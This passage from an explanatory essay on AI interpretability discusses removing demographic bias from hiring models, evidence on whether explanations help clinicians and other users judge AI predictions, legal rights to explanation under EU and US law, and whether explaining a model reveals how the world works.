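He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After erasure with the *LEACE* formula, an attacker who saw only the activations did worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations still revealed who had a tube. The researchers' alternative makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead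 of across all patients, and it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary erasure had lost in detecting collapsed lungs.

In the bank example, this alternative would remove group differences among equally good borrowers but leave the overall difference in place. Karvonen and Marks largely avoided the conflict because they computed their directions from scenarios that varied only in demographic details, so race was unrelated to merit. Developers who compute a direction from real applicants' records would have to choose which kind of equality they want.

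Swapping names also ignores other ways a person's life might have been different. Anderson and colleagues try to account for these by using a language model to predict which other features would have changed along with the protected attribute. They acknowledge that the result depends on the causal assumptions behind these predictions.

### How much understanding an edit needs

Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias by counting interviews and removed it by subtracting one average from another. They needed texts labelled by race and gender, but could do this without knowing how the models got from a name to a decision. So their success supports the claim that developers can remove some biases, but gives little support to the claim that reading an explanation makes this possible.

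A successful edit isn't strong evidence of understanding either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined a method for making a language model more truthful. The method used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and edited only those. The same kind of edit on random heads had little effect, which suggested that the model represented truthfulness in the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. Editing 16 random heads this way often worked as well as editing the chosen 16, and about as well as retraining the whole model. When they edited single heads picked at random, five of the 24 they tried were each enough alone.

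This result is about truthfulness, and Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, so they made no claim about where a model represents race. Their method is simple, but it draws on interpretability research, which had found that concepts often behave like directions. They therefore expected a direction computed from artificial scenarios to carry over to real résumés, and it did.

A method called SHIFT relies more on human understanding. A person reads descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features, picks out those related to gender and switches them off. In the original study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, this made a classifier of people's professions less dependent on gender. This is the kind of case the bias argument describes, where someone finds the problem in an explanation and fixes it there. However, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the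 task was too simple to be a meaningful test, because features tied to particular words could be enough to solve it.

All of these methods need access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but edited only open models. An employer that uses a closed model can run the résumé test and report the result, but only the model's provider can apply the edit.

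### Retraining and reweighting

Developers can also fix a bias by changing what the model learns from. They can add a copy of each training example with the gender swapped, or give some examples more weight. Suppose a company's records show that it hired 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The overall hiring rate is 45 per cent, so the developers give each hired man a weight of 45/60 = 0.75 and each hired woman a weight of 45/30 = 1.5. They weight the rejected candidates in the same way, by 55/40 for men and 55/70 for women. Both groups then have a hiring rate of 45 per cent in the weighted data.

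These methods need only the records, not an explanation of the model. According to Chand and colleagues, they can be more robust than edits to activations. However, they take a lot of computation for a large model and require the training data. Someone must also know which groups to balance.

Retraining can make a bias worse. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 language models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models that developers had trained further to follow instructions and human preferences selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than otherwise identical White candidates. They selected disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. In ten pairs of models that differed only in this further training, the training made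 the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability.

The versions without the further training are not a good example of fairness, because they hardly responded to qualifications either. But the further training affected the groups differently, and Wang and colleagues think the training data may explain why. In the one family of models whose training data they could inspect, disability appeared less often than race or gender, and the gap was larger in passages that argued for equal treatment. If they are right, developers could try adding passages that argue for equal treatment of disabled people, though the study didn't test this.

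A model's bias depends on how it is trained as well as on the data. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) studied models that convert text into numbers to match people with jobs. Training them further by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, significantly increased gender bias compared with the original model.

Karvonen and Marks compared their edit with prompts but not with retraining, so their study doesn't show whether editing or retraining would work better for hiring. In Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness, retraining did far better than an edit based on the difference between averages. An edit is quicker to apply and easier to undo, which may matter more to a company that discovers a bias in a model it is already using. With either method, the company would have to repeat the paired test on its own prompts and check the overall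 acceptance rate to find out whether the fix had worked.

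## What justifies relying on a prediction

After developers fix a model's known biases, it will still get some cases wrong, so its users have to decide which predictions to act on. The reliance argument is that seeing the model's reasons helps users accept its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, with mixed results. Some philosophers and doctors think users need the model to have a good track record and don't need to see its reasons.

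### Trust and well-placed trust

People trust a model, in one sense, if they are willing to act on its predictions. Their trust is well placed if they accept the right predictions and reject the wrong ones. An explanation can make people more willing to act on predictions without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI. But Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) later noted in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* that the gain in accuracy over AI without explanations in that study was not statistically significant.

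A simple calculation shows how hard it is to improve on a good model. Suppose the bank's model predicts whether applicants will repay and is right in a share p of cases. A loan officer overrules a share w of its wrong predictions and a share r of its right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong prediction always gives the right one. The officer and the model together are therefore right in

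p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

of cases. This is better than the model alone only if w/r is greater than p/(1 − p). If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the officer has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a right one.

Suppose the officer sees 1,000 applicants, and the predictions are wrong for 100 of them. The officer overrules 30 of the wrong predictions and 45 of the 900 right ones. The officer can clearly tell them apart, since those are 30 per cent of the wrong predictions and 5 per cent of the right ones. Yet the final decisions are right in 885 cases, fewer than the 900 that would have been right if the officer had accepted every prediction.

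An explanation could therefore raise accuracy from 885 to 900 by persuading the officer to stop objecting, even though the officer would then catch no errors. To find out whether explanations help people judge when to trust a model, researchers have to include cases where the model is wrong and analyze those cases separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct.

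### Readable models and unusual apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a readable model helps people notice its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, and with its weights either shown or hidden. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that the predictions were almost always identical and only the presentation differed.

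In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price each time, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

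People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's mistaken prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, gave the same results.

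These explanations were completely faithful, because the weights were the model. They included the large weight on bathrooms, which was the clue people needed. So the reliance argument failed at its second premise, that people can tell good reasons from bad ones.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Because the note described only the apartment, a bank could add a similar warning to a black box.

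The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and professionals might read a model more carefully.

### Clinicians with a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

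About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction.

Clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, gives these changes from that baseline:

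| AI model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did slightly better with heatmaps than without them, for both models, but those who saw heatmaps still did much worse with the biased model than with no AI. The difference was similar for the two models (1.5 and 2.2 points). It should have been much larger for the biased model if the heatmaps had exposed its bad reasons.

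The study was an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients. They might also be more hurried.

### Trials in which explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in favour of explanations. In a Siemens factory, workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, spending about ten seconds on each. All saw a quality score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points. In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and heatmaps improved their performance by 4.7 points.

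These were real tasks, and the people doing them were experts. The heatmaps also had an advantage over Jabbour's because they pointed to something people could check. A worker who sees a highlighted corner of a circuit board can look for a missing component there. This could help even if the heatmap poorly described how the AI reached its score.

The reported accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so participants had few chances to reject a wrong prediction. The overall gains show that the heatmaps were useful, but are weak evidence that people became better at spotting the AI's errors.

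Chanda and colleagues found a smaller gain from an AI that explained its diagnoses with visual signs dermatologists already use. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin lesions, half of them melanomas. Their average accuracy, counting melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 79.9 per cent with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with predictions and explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But everyone saw the explanations in the second round, on the same images as in the first, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the images again. The researchers think this is unlikely because doctors tend not to remember medical images well.

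Other studies have found less benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further improvement.

### Pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people making yes-or-no decisions. People given an AI's predictions and explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of this improvement came from the predictions. Compared with predictions alone, explanations added 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with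 explanations would beat a random person with predictions alone about 52.5 per cent of the time.

Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias from their design or reporting, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

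A larger analysis covers generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and summarise 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The loan calculation predicts this result when people can't tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones reliably enough.

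AI help improved people's performance more in studies where the AI gave explanations than in studies where it didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or better AI.

Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 older studies, only ten of which had given participants this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. None of the studies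 had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

If feedback is responsible, explanations may have a more modest role. People may judge a model's reasons poorly at first but be able to learn which reasons tend to accompany its mistakes. The participants who priced apartments also got feedback, but only on ten ordinary apartments, so they could not learn how the model handled unusual ones.

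### A record instead of a reason

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required the kind of understanding that people demand from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Prescribing these drugs was justified because patients who took them did better. London thinks the same standard should apply to AI, and that regulators should limit each system to the tasks it has been shown to work for.

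Computational reliabilism, a more general version of this view, holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow that process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses how it extends to machine learning. Durán and Formanek accept several kinds of evidence of reliability besides past accuracy: checks that the program does what its makers intended, tests of whether results survive small changes, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. The theory doesn't specify how to combine this evidence or determine the range of cases in which a model is reliable.

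In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods can't show a doctor whether to believe a prediction about a particular patient. A heatmap shows where in an image a model responded but not what it responded to, so the doctor is likely to assume it was whatever a doctor would have noticed there. They recommend testing models thoroughly on patients from many places instead, though they think explanations can help developers and auditors study how a model behaves overall.

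A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening shows what a good record looks like. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI helped decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results showed that radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do with AI.

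The AI marked suspicious areas on some mammograms, so radiologists had some guidance about where to look. But the trial could show that the procedure worked even if nobody knew why the AI marked those areas. The trial measured how radiologists and the AI perform together, which is what matters to a hospital, so it would not justify using the AI without radiologists.

### Where records fail

A record of accurate predictions is evidence only about cases like those it covers. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network that replaced a slow calculation inside a climate model. It was accurate in conditions like those in its training data but failed when the sea surface was more than four degrees warmer. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied was less accurate at a new hospital.

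Someone who relies on track records can fairly reply that these models were never reliable outside the tested range, but people then need to know when they have left that range. Climate scientists can check whether the temperature is still within it, but a doctor may not know that the hospital's new scanner produces images unlike those in the trial.

Caruana's pneumonia case is more difficult for London's view. The models predicted deaths well, and more testing on the same kind of data would not have revealed the danger of using them to decide admissions. The researchers found the danger by reading the rule about asthma. A randomised trial of admissions based on the model might also have revealed it, but some patients might have died as a result. London's comparison with drugs therefore works best for systems whose actual use has been tested in a trial, as the mammography system's has, but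 most AI models have only been tested on stored data.

Averages can also hide poor results for small groups. Suppose a model is right for 96 per cent of 9,500 patients but only 76 per cent of the other 500. Its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent. A hospital could discover this by calculating accuracy separately for each group, without explaining the model. But if the records included only 50 patients from the smaller group, the estimate of 76 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. For very rare conditions, there may be no useful records.

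The quality of explanations can also vary between groups, so they don't automatically solve this problem. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that assesses surgeons' skills. The system's explanations for its assessments of needle handling were less reliable for operations on large prostates than on small ones.

The evidence so far supports relying on a prediction mainly because of the model's record in testing, provided that the testing covered the same task, the same kind of patient or applicant, and the way people will use the model. Explanations are most useful before and around this testing, when experts have time to look for faults that the data can't reveal. There is much less evidence that explanations help a busy person judge individual predictions.

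### What the refused applicant is owed

A good record may justify the bank in relying on its model, but it doesn't help an applicant learn whether the bank used the wrong income figure, or what to change before applying again. The law in Europe and the United States gives people some rights to be given reasons, whether or not the model is accurate. Developers seldom have these legal requirements in mind. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 8.8 per cent of respondents gave compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations.

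The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

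The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

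Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is one of the high-risk uses. The organisation has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, so a bank that refuses a loan would have to explain the loan officer's part in the refusal as well as the model's. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

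The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for credit scoring. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, a delay could affect it too, so an applicant who wants to use it should check the Act's current dates.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons for a refusal of credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the main reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it considered. Telling an applicant that their score was too low isn't enough, but the lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against them.

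### Whether attribution scores are enough

Feature attribution fits the American rule fairly well. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, one acceptable way to choose reasons in a points-based system is to find the factors where the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In a linear model with independent features, SHAP does the same calculation.

The lender would need interventional SHAP, though, because conditional SHAP could lead it to report a reason that played no part in the decision. A lender could also try several attribution methods and report whichever reasons sounded best.

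Attribution scores poorly match what the European court suggested. The bank in the earlier example approves only applicants with both a high income and long employment. If it refused someone with neither, it could truthfully list income and employment as its reasons in an American refusal letter. But SHAP scores wouldn't show this applicant that improving only one would not change the decision. To explain that, the bank would need to run the model again on changed inputs.

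This kind of explanation has its own limits. A bank whose model uses dozens of features can't list every combination that would have led to approval, so it has to choose which ones to mention, and applicants can't act on some changes, such as being ten years older. The explanation also applies only to the model that made the decision. If the bank retrains its model before the applicant has saved enough to reapply, the changes it described may no longer be enough.

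## From explaining a model to explaining the world

When a bank's model leads to a refusal, a faithful explanation of the model helps explain the refusal, because the model helped produce it. A model that predicts storms plays no part in producing them, yet according to the discovery argument, scientists who have an accurate model of storms and a faithful explanation of that model know how storms work.

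Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes understanding a model from understanding with a model. The first means explaining the model itself, such as why it gives a certain output, while the second means using the model to explain the data or the part of the world that the data came from.

### A perfect forecast from a barometer

If a model predicted storms perfectly from the position of a barometer's needle, a faithful explanation would list the needle as the only thing the model uses. Both premises of the discovery argument would then be true, but holding the needle still would not prevent a storm. The needle moves because the air pressure falls, and the weather that lowers the pressure also brings the storm.

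Oh and Jin explain why the argument fails in such cases. The explanation approximates the model, and the model approximates the phenomenon, but scientists check each approximation separately. They test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses information about the causes and mechanisms behind the outcomes, so even perfect results on both can't show that the model works as the phenomenon does.

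Oh and Jin accept the reliabilist view that a good record justifies believing a model's predictions. A barometer's thousand correct forecasts are a good reason to expect tomorrow's storm, but not to think that the needle causes it.

The barometer model's forecasts would fail as soon as somebody moved the needle, so one could argue that the model isn't reliable. Moving the needle is a good test, but it is an experiment on the world, and ordinary test data contain no barometers that people have tampered with.

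### When more testing doesn't help

Oh and Jin work through three cases, and the model agrees with the phenomenon more widely in each case than in the one before. They begin with the COVID-19 networks of DeGrave and colleagues, whose saliency maps highlighted the left and right markers on the images in the same way as the lungs. Researchers could tell that the markers were spurious only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for. In this case, testing at new hospitals also exposed the problem.

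Now suppose that infected patients lie differently from healthy ones at every hospital where anyone can test the network. A network that uses posture would then make the same predictions as one that uses signs of disease. Testing at more of these hospitals wouldn't help, because posture and disease go together at all of them. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could create one by editing an existing image, or find a ward where all patients lie the same way. Either way, they would have to know something about the disease or the ward that neither the test results nor the explanation contains.

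A faithful explanation would still be valuable here, because it would show that one network uses posture and the other doesn't. A doctor would see at once which to distrust, because the doctor already knows that posture is not a symptom. But scientists studying something they don't yet understand may not know which features in an explanation should make them distrust a model.

The last case is a model that is right about every possible input and uses no spurious feature. For example, suppose a staircase lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. One model checks whether at least one switch is up and then whether both are. Another checks whether only the first is up and whether only the second is up. Both models are always right, but faithful explanations of them would describe different steps.

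Suppose the lamp has two wires between its switches, each carrying current in one of those two positions. The second model then matches the wiring. A scientist who happened to train it would have a true account of the lamp, but a colleague with the other model would have equally good evidence for a false one. Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist is right by luck and doesn't know how the lamp works. Cutting one of the wires would show which model is correct, because the lamp would then light in only one of the two positions.

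If scientists allowed only models that are built like the phenomenon, a faithful explanation of such a model would describe the phenomenon correctly, as Oh and Jin agree. But scientists would have to know the phenomenon's structure already in order to impose it. The restriction also ensures a match only in the features it specifies, so a model forced to have two paths could still differ from the lamp in how each path works.

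This argument shows that reliability and faithfulness can't establish a mechanism by themselves. Accurate predictions can still rule out mechanisms that would have produced different outcomes, but many others remain. In *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, McCormick (2026) argues that modern machine learning does best on data with very many features that stand in for the real causes, and that many incompatible mechanisms usually fit such data about equally well. He considers this especially hazardous when large language models supply the explanations.

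### Possible causes and actual causes

A how-possibly explanation describes how a phenomenon could come about, while a how-actually explanation describes how it does. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan illustrates the difference with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation.

Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though the rule allows a coin to stay among neighbours who are mostly of the other kind. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city without any institutional racism, but not that they did so in any real city. Researchers tested whether they had in the early 1990s and found limited evidence that such preferences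 are one cause of actual segregation.

Sullivan calls the lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty". In her view, link uncertainty is the main limit on how much people can understand with a model, and the model's opacity matters much less. People can learn the same things about cities from Schelling's model whether they run it with coins or on a computer, and whether or not anyone follows each move, but what they can learn does depend on studies of real people's preferences.

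She supports this by comparing three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its makers trained it mostly on white skin, which limits this understanding to some patients.
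- Deep Patient predicts many diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, and its makers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Its patterns are worth investigating, but they don't yet explain why people fall ill.
- The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91 per cent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory that traces orientation to hormones before birth. But many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

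These cases support Sullivan's claim that outside evidence matters. They give weaker support to her claim that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are opaque, so comparing them can't show what difference opacity makes. The objection to the third network also depends on knowing something about which features it used.

Sullivan thinks neural networks can be useful in the same way as idealised scientific models. Schelling's model of segregation, for example, uses coins to represent people, and even though coins are nothing like people, nobody rejects the model for that reason. Oh and Jin accept a version of this view. They think an explanation of an accurate model can suggest a possible mechanism if existing theory, evidence from better-understood systems or a feasible experiment gives scientists some reason to take it seriously. Without such a reason, even a how-possibly explanation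 may describe only a quirk of the training data.

### A stricter standard

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, whose work Oh and Jin draw on, hold the stricter view that understanding why something happens requires an explanation close to the actual one. In their view, a how-possibly explanation gives at most a weaker kind of understanding, which means knowing facts about a subject and seeing connections between them, even if only statistical ones. By this standard, Deep Patient could help doctors learn which conditions tend to occur together, but not why a patient developed one of them.

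Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with Schelling's model. Schelling wrote a simple rule, so anyone can identify the proposed cause and test it. Nobody has stated as simply what a large neural network computes. Without knowing which features a network uses, scientists can't tell whether it succeeds because of spurious correlations, so its opacity is partly why the link is uncertain.

This objection seems right, but Sullivan's position leaves room for much of it. She never claimed that a complete black box would be enough, and she relies on methods such as saliency maps to catch obvious proxies. In a later restatement, she says that what matters is the high-level features a model relies on and, above all, how they connect to the world, not the model's inner details. She also argues, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), that when mistakes would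 be more harmful, scientists need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model. The remaining dispute is about how much of the network scientists have to understand before they know what to test.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan exaggerates how much these models explain and misidentifies what is uncertain. In Jensen's view, a model trained on good data is already connected to the world because it has found real statistical dependencies, but scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind them. This fits the barometer example, where the needle and the storm clearly go together but it is doubtful that one causes the other. Jensen compares machine-learning models to phenomenological models, which describe regularities in the evidence without giving their causes.

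### From defending explanations to limiting them

Nick Oh, who co-wrote the 2026 argument, had earlier defended explanation methods. His *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compared them to the explanations human experts give. Experts often make good decisions but give reasons that don't match how they made them. In studies Oh cites, where experts directed their attention often didn't fit their own accounts. People trust experts anyway because of their track records, and Oh suggested that scientists could similarly accept imperfect explanations of a model if using them reliably produced knowledge.

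He attached two conditions. An explanation has to be true within limits that scientists state openly, and scientists have to use it in a cycle where explanations suggest hypotheses, experiments test them, and the results guide the next explanations. He excluded methods that do no better than assigning scores at random.

The comparison with experts supports less than the 2024 paper's argument requires. A radiologist's track record is a reason to believe her diagnosis, but not her account of how she reached it. Even a correct account would describe her reasoning, not how the disease works. The 2026 paper distinguishes between a conclusion, an account of how it was reached, and an explanation of the phenomenon itself.

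Both papers require experiments, so they are closer than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over what justifies a scientific claim. In 2024, Oh argued that a well-tested process of interpretation could make explanations a legitimate source of scientific knowledge. In 2026, he and Jin argued that the justification for any claim about a mechanism comes from outside the model and its explanation. They leave open how much outside evidence is enough, so a scientist can't tell from their argument when to stop looking for it.

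### Explanations as statistical estimates

Scientists can also seek something weaker than a mechanism. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) treats an explanation as an estimate of some property of the data's distribution, with a stated margin of error.

They separate this from auditing a model. An auditor wants to know what the model does, even with inputs that could never occur. A scientist wants to learn about the world and needs realistic inputs. The scientist should therefore start with a question about the world and check whether the best possible model could answer it. If training penalises the square of each error, the best possible model is

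m(x) = E[Y | X = x],

the average outcome among cases with features x. Any question that scientists can answer from m, together with the distribution of the features, is one that a good trained model can answer approximately.

Their example concerns students in Portugal, where grades run from 0 to 20. A researcher wants to know how maths grades vary with grades in Portuguese. She has a neural network that predicts maths grades from all the recorded features, and its average squared error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone. No single weight in the network gives her this relationship, but she can average the network's predictions for students with a given Portuguese grade.

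In a smaller version with invented numbers, a school has 100 students with a grade of 10 in Portuguese and 100 with a 14, and a network predicts each student's maths grade from their Portuguese grade and how much they study.

| Portuguese grade | Predicted maths grade, little study | Predicted maths grade, much study | Share who study a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 13 | 25% |
| 14 | 11 | 15 | 75% |

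The average prediction for students with a 10 is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 13 = 10. For students with a 14, it is 0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × 15 = 14. The researcher can report that students with a 14 in Portuguese score about 4 points higher in maths than students with a 10.

She also has to say how uncertain this is. One source of error is the limited number of students. The predictions for the 100 students with a 10 have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the 95 per cent interval for their average is about 10 ± 0.3. The other source is the network, which is not the best possible model. Suppose she retrains it on many resampled versions of the data, and the average prediction varies with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the two errors are independent, the combined interval is

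10 ± 1.96 × √(0.17² + 0.8²) ≈ 10 ± 1.6.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, as it did in the Portuguese example. There, the estimates were precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but not outside that range, where few students scored. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because resampling can understate the variation and the calculation assumes that training would produce the best possible model on average, an assumption nobody can test.

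For this question, the researcher could simply have averaged the students' actual maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is expensive to measure or still in the future. They acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply to images, because scientists seldom have questions about single pixels. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2025) give a guide to methods that rank features across a whole dataset, explaining what each ranking means and which ones suit scientific inference.

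### Where causal assumptions come in

The 4-point difference doesn't show that tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. To tell whether it would, the researcher has to make an assumption about what causes what.

Suppose that study time affects both grades and that they have no other common cause. She should then compare students who study equally. Half of all the students study a lot, so she gives each column of predictions a weight of one half:

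- With a 10 in Portuguese: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 13 = 11.
- With a 14 in Portuguese: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 15 = 13.

On this assumption, raising the Portuguese grade from 10 to 14 adds 2 points in maths. The other 2 points of the original difference arise because students with better Portuguese grades also study more.

Suppose instead that doing well in Portuguese encourages students to study, and that nothing else affects both grades. The extra study is then part of the effect of better Portuguese, and the right answer is 4. If something unrecorded, such as help from parents, affects both grades, neither answer may be right. The data, the network and its predictions are the same in all three cases.

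In general, averaging the predictions over everyone's study time gives a causal effect only if the features the researcher adjusts for meet the backdoor criterion. They must block every route by which a common cause could link the two grades, and they must not be effects of the Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the model must also predict the average outcome as well as possible. The researcher can't check the backdoor criterion by explaining the network. She needs knowledge about students, or an experiment that gives some of them tutoring at random.

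The barometer needle easily passes the statistical test, since storms are more likely when it falls. A claim limited to that association is true and useful, and Freiesleben and colleagues show how to make such claims precise.

### Interpretability in the physical sciences

Physicists and engineers often want more than a statistical pattern, and some use machine learning to search for equations. The SINDy method, for example, picks a few terms from a list of candidates to describe how a system changes over time. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, compared how 16 papers in this field use the word "interpretable". All 16 associated it with short equations, and only two with the physical mechanism behind an equation.

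Rowan and Doostan think that a short equation can be as mysterious as a neural network. Suppose an engineer pushes on the end of a beam with force F and finds that it moves by

u = λ₁F − λ₂F².

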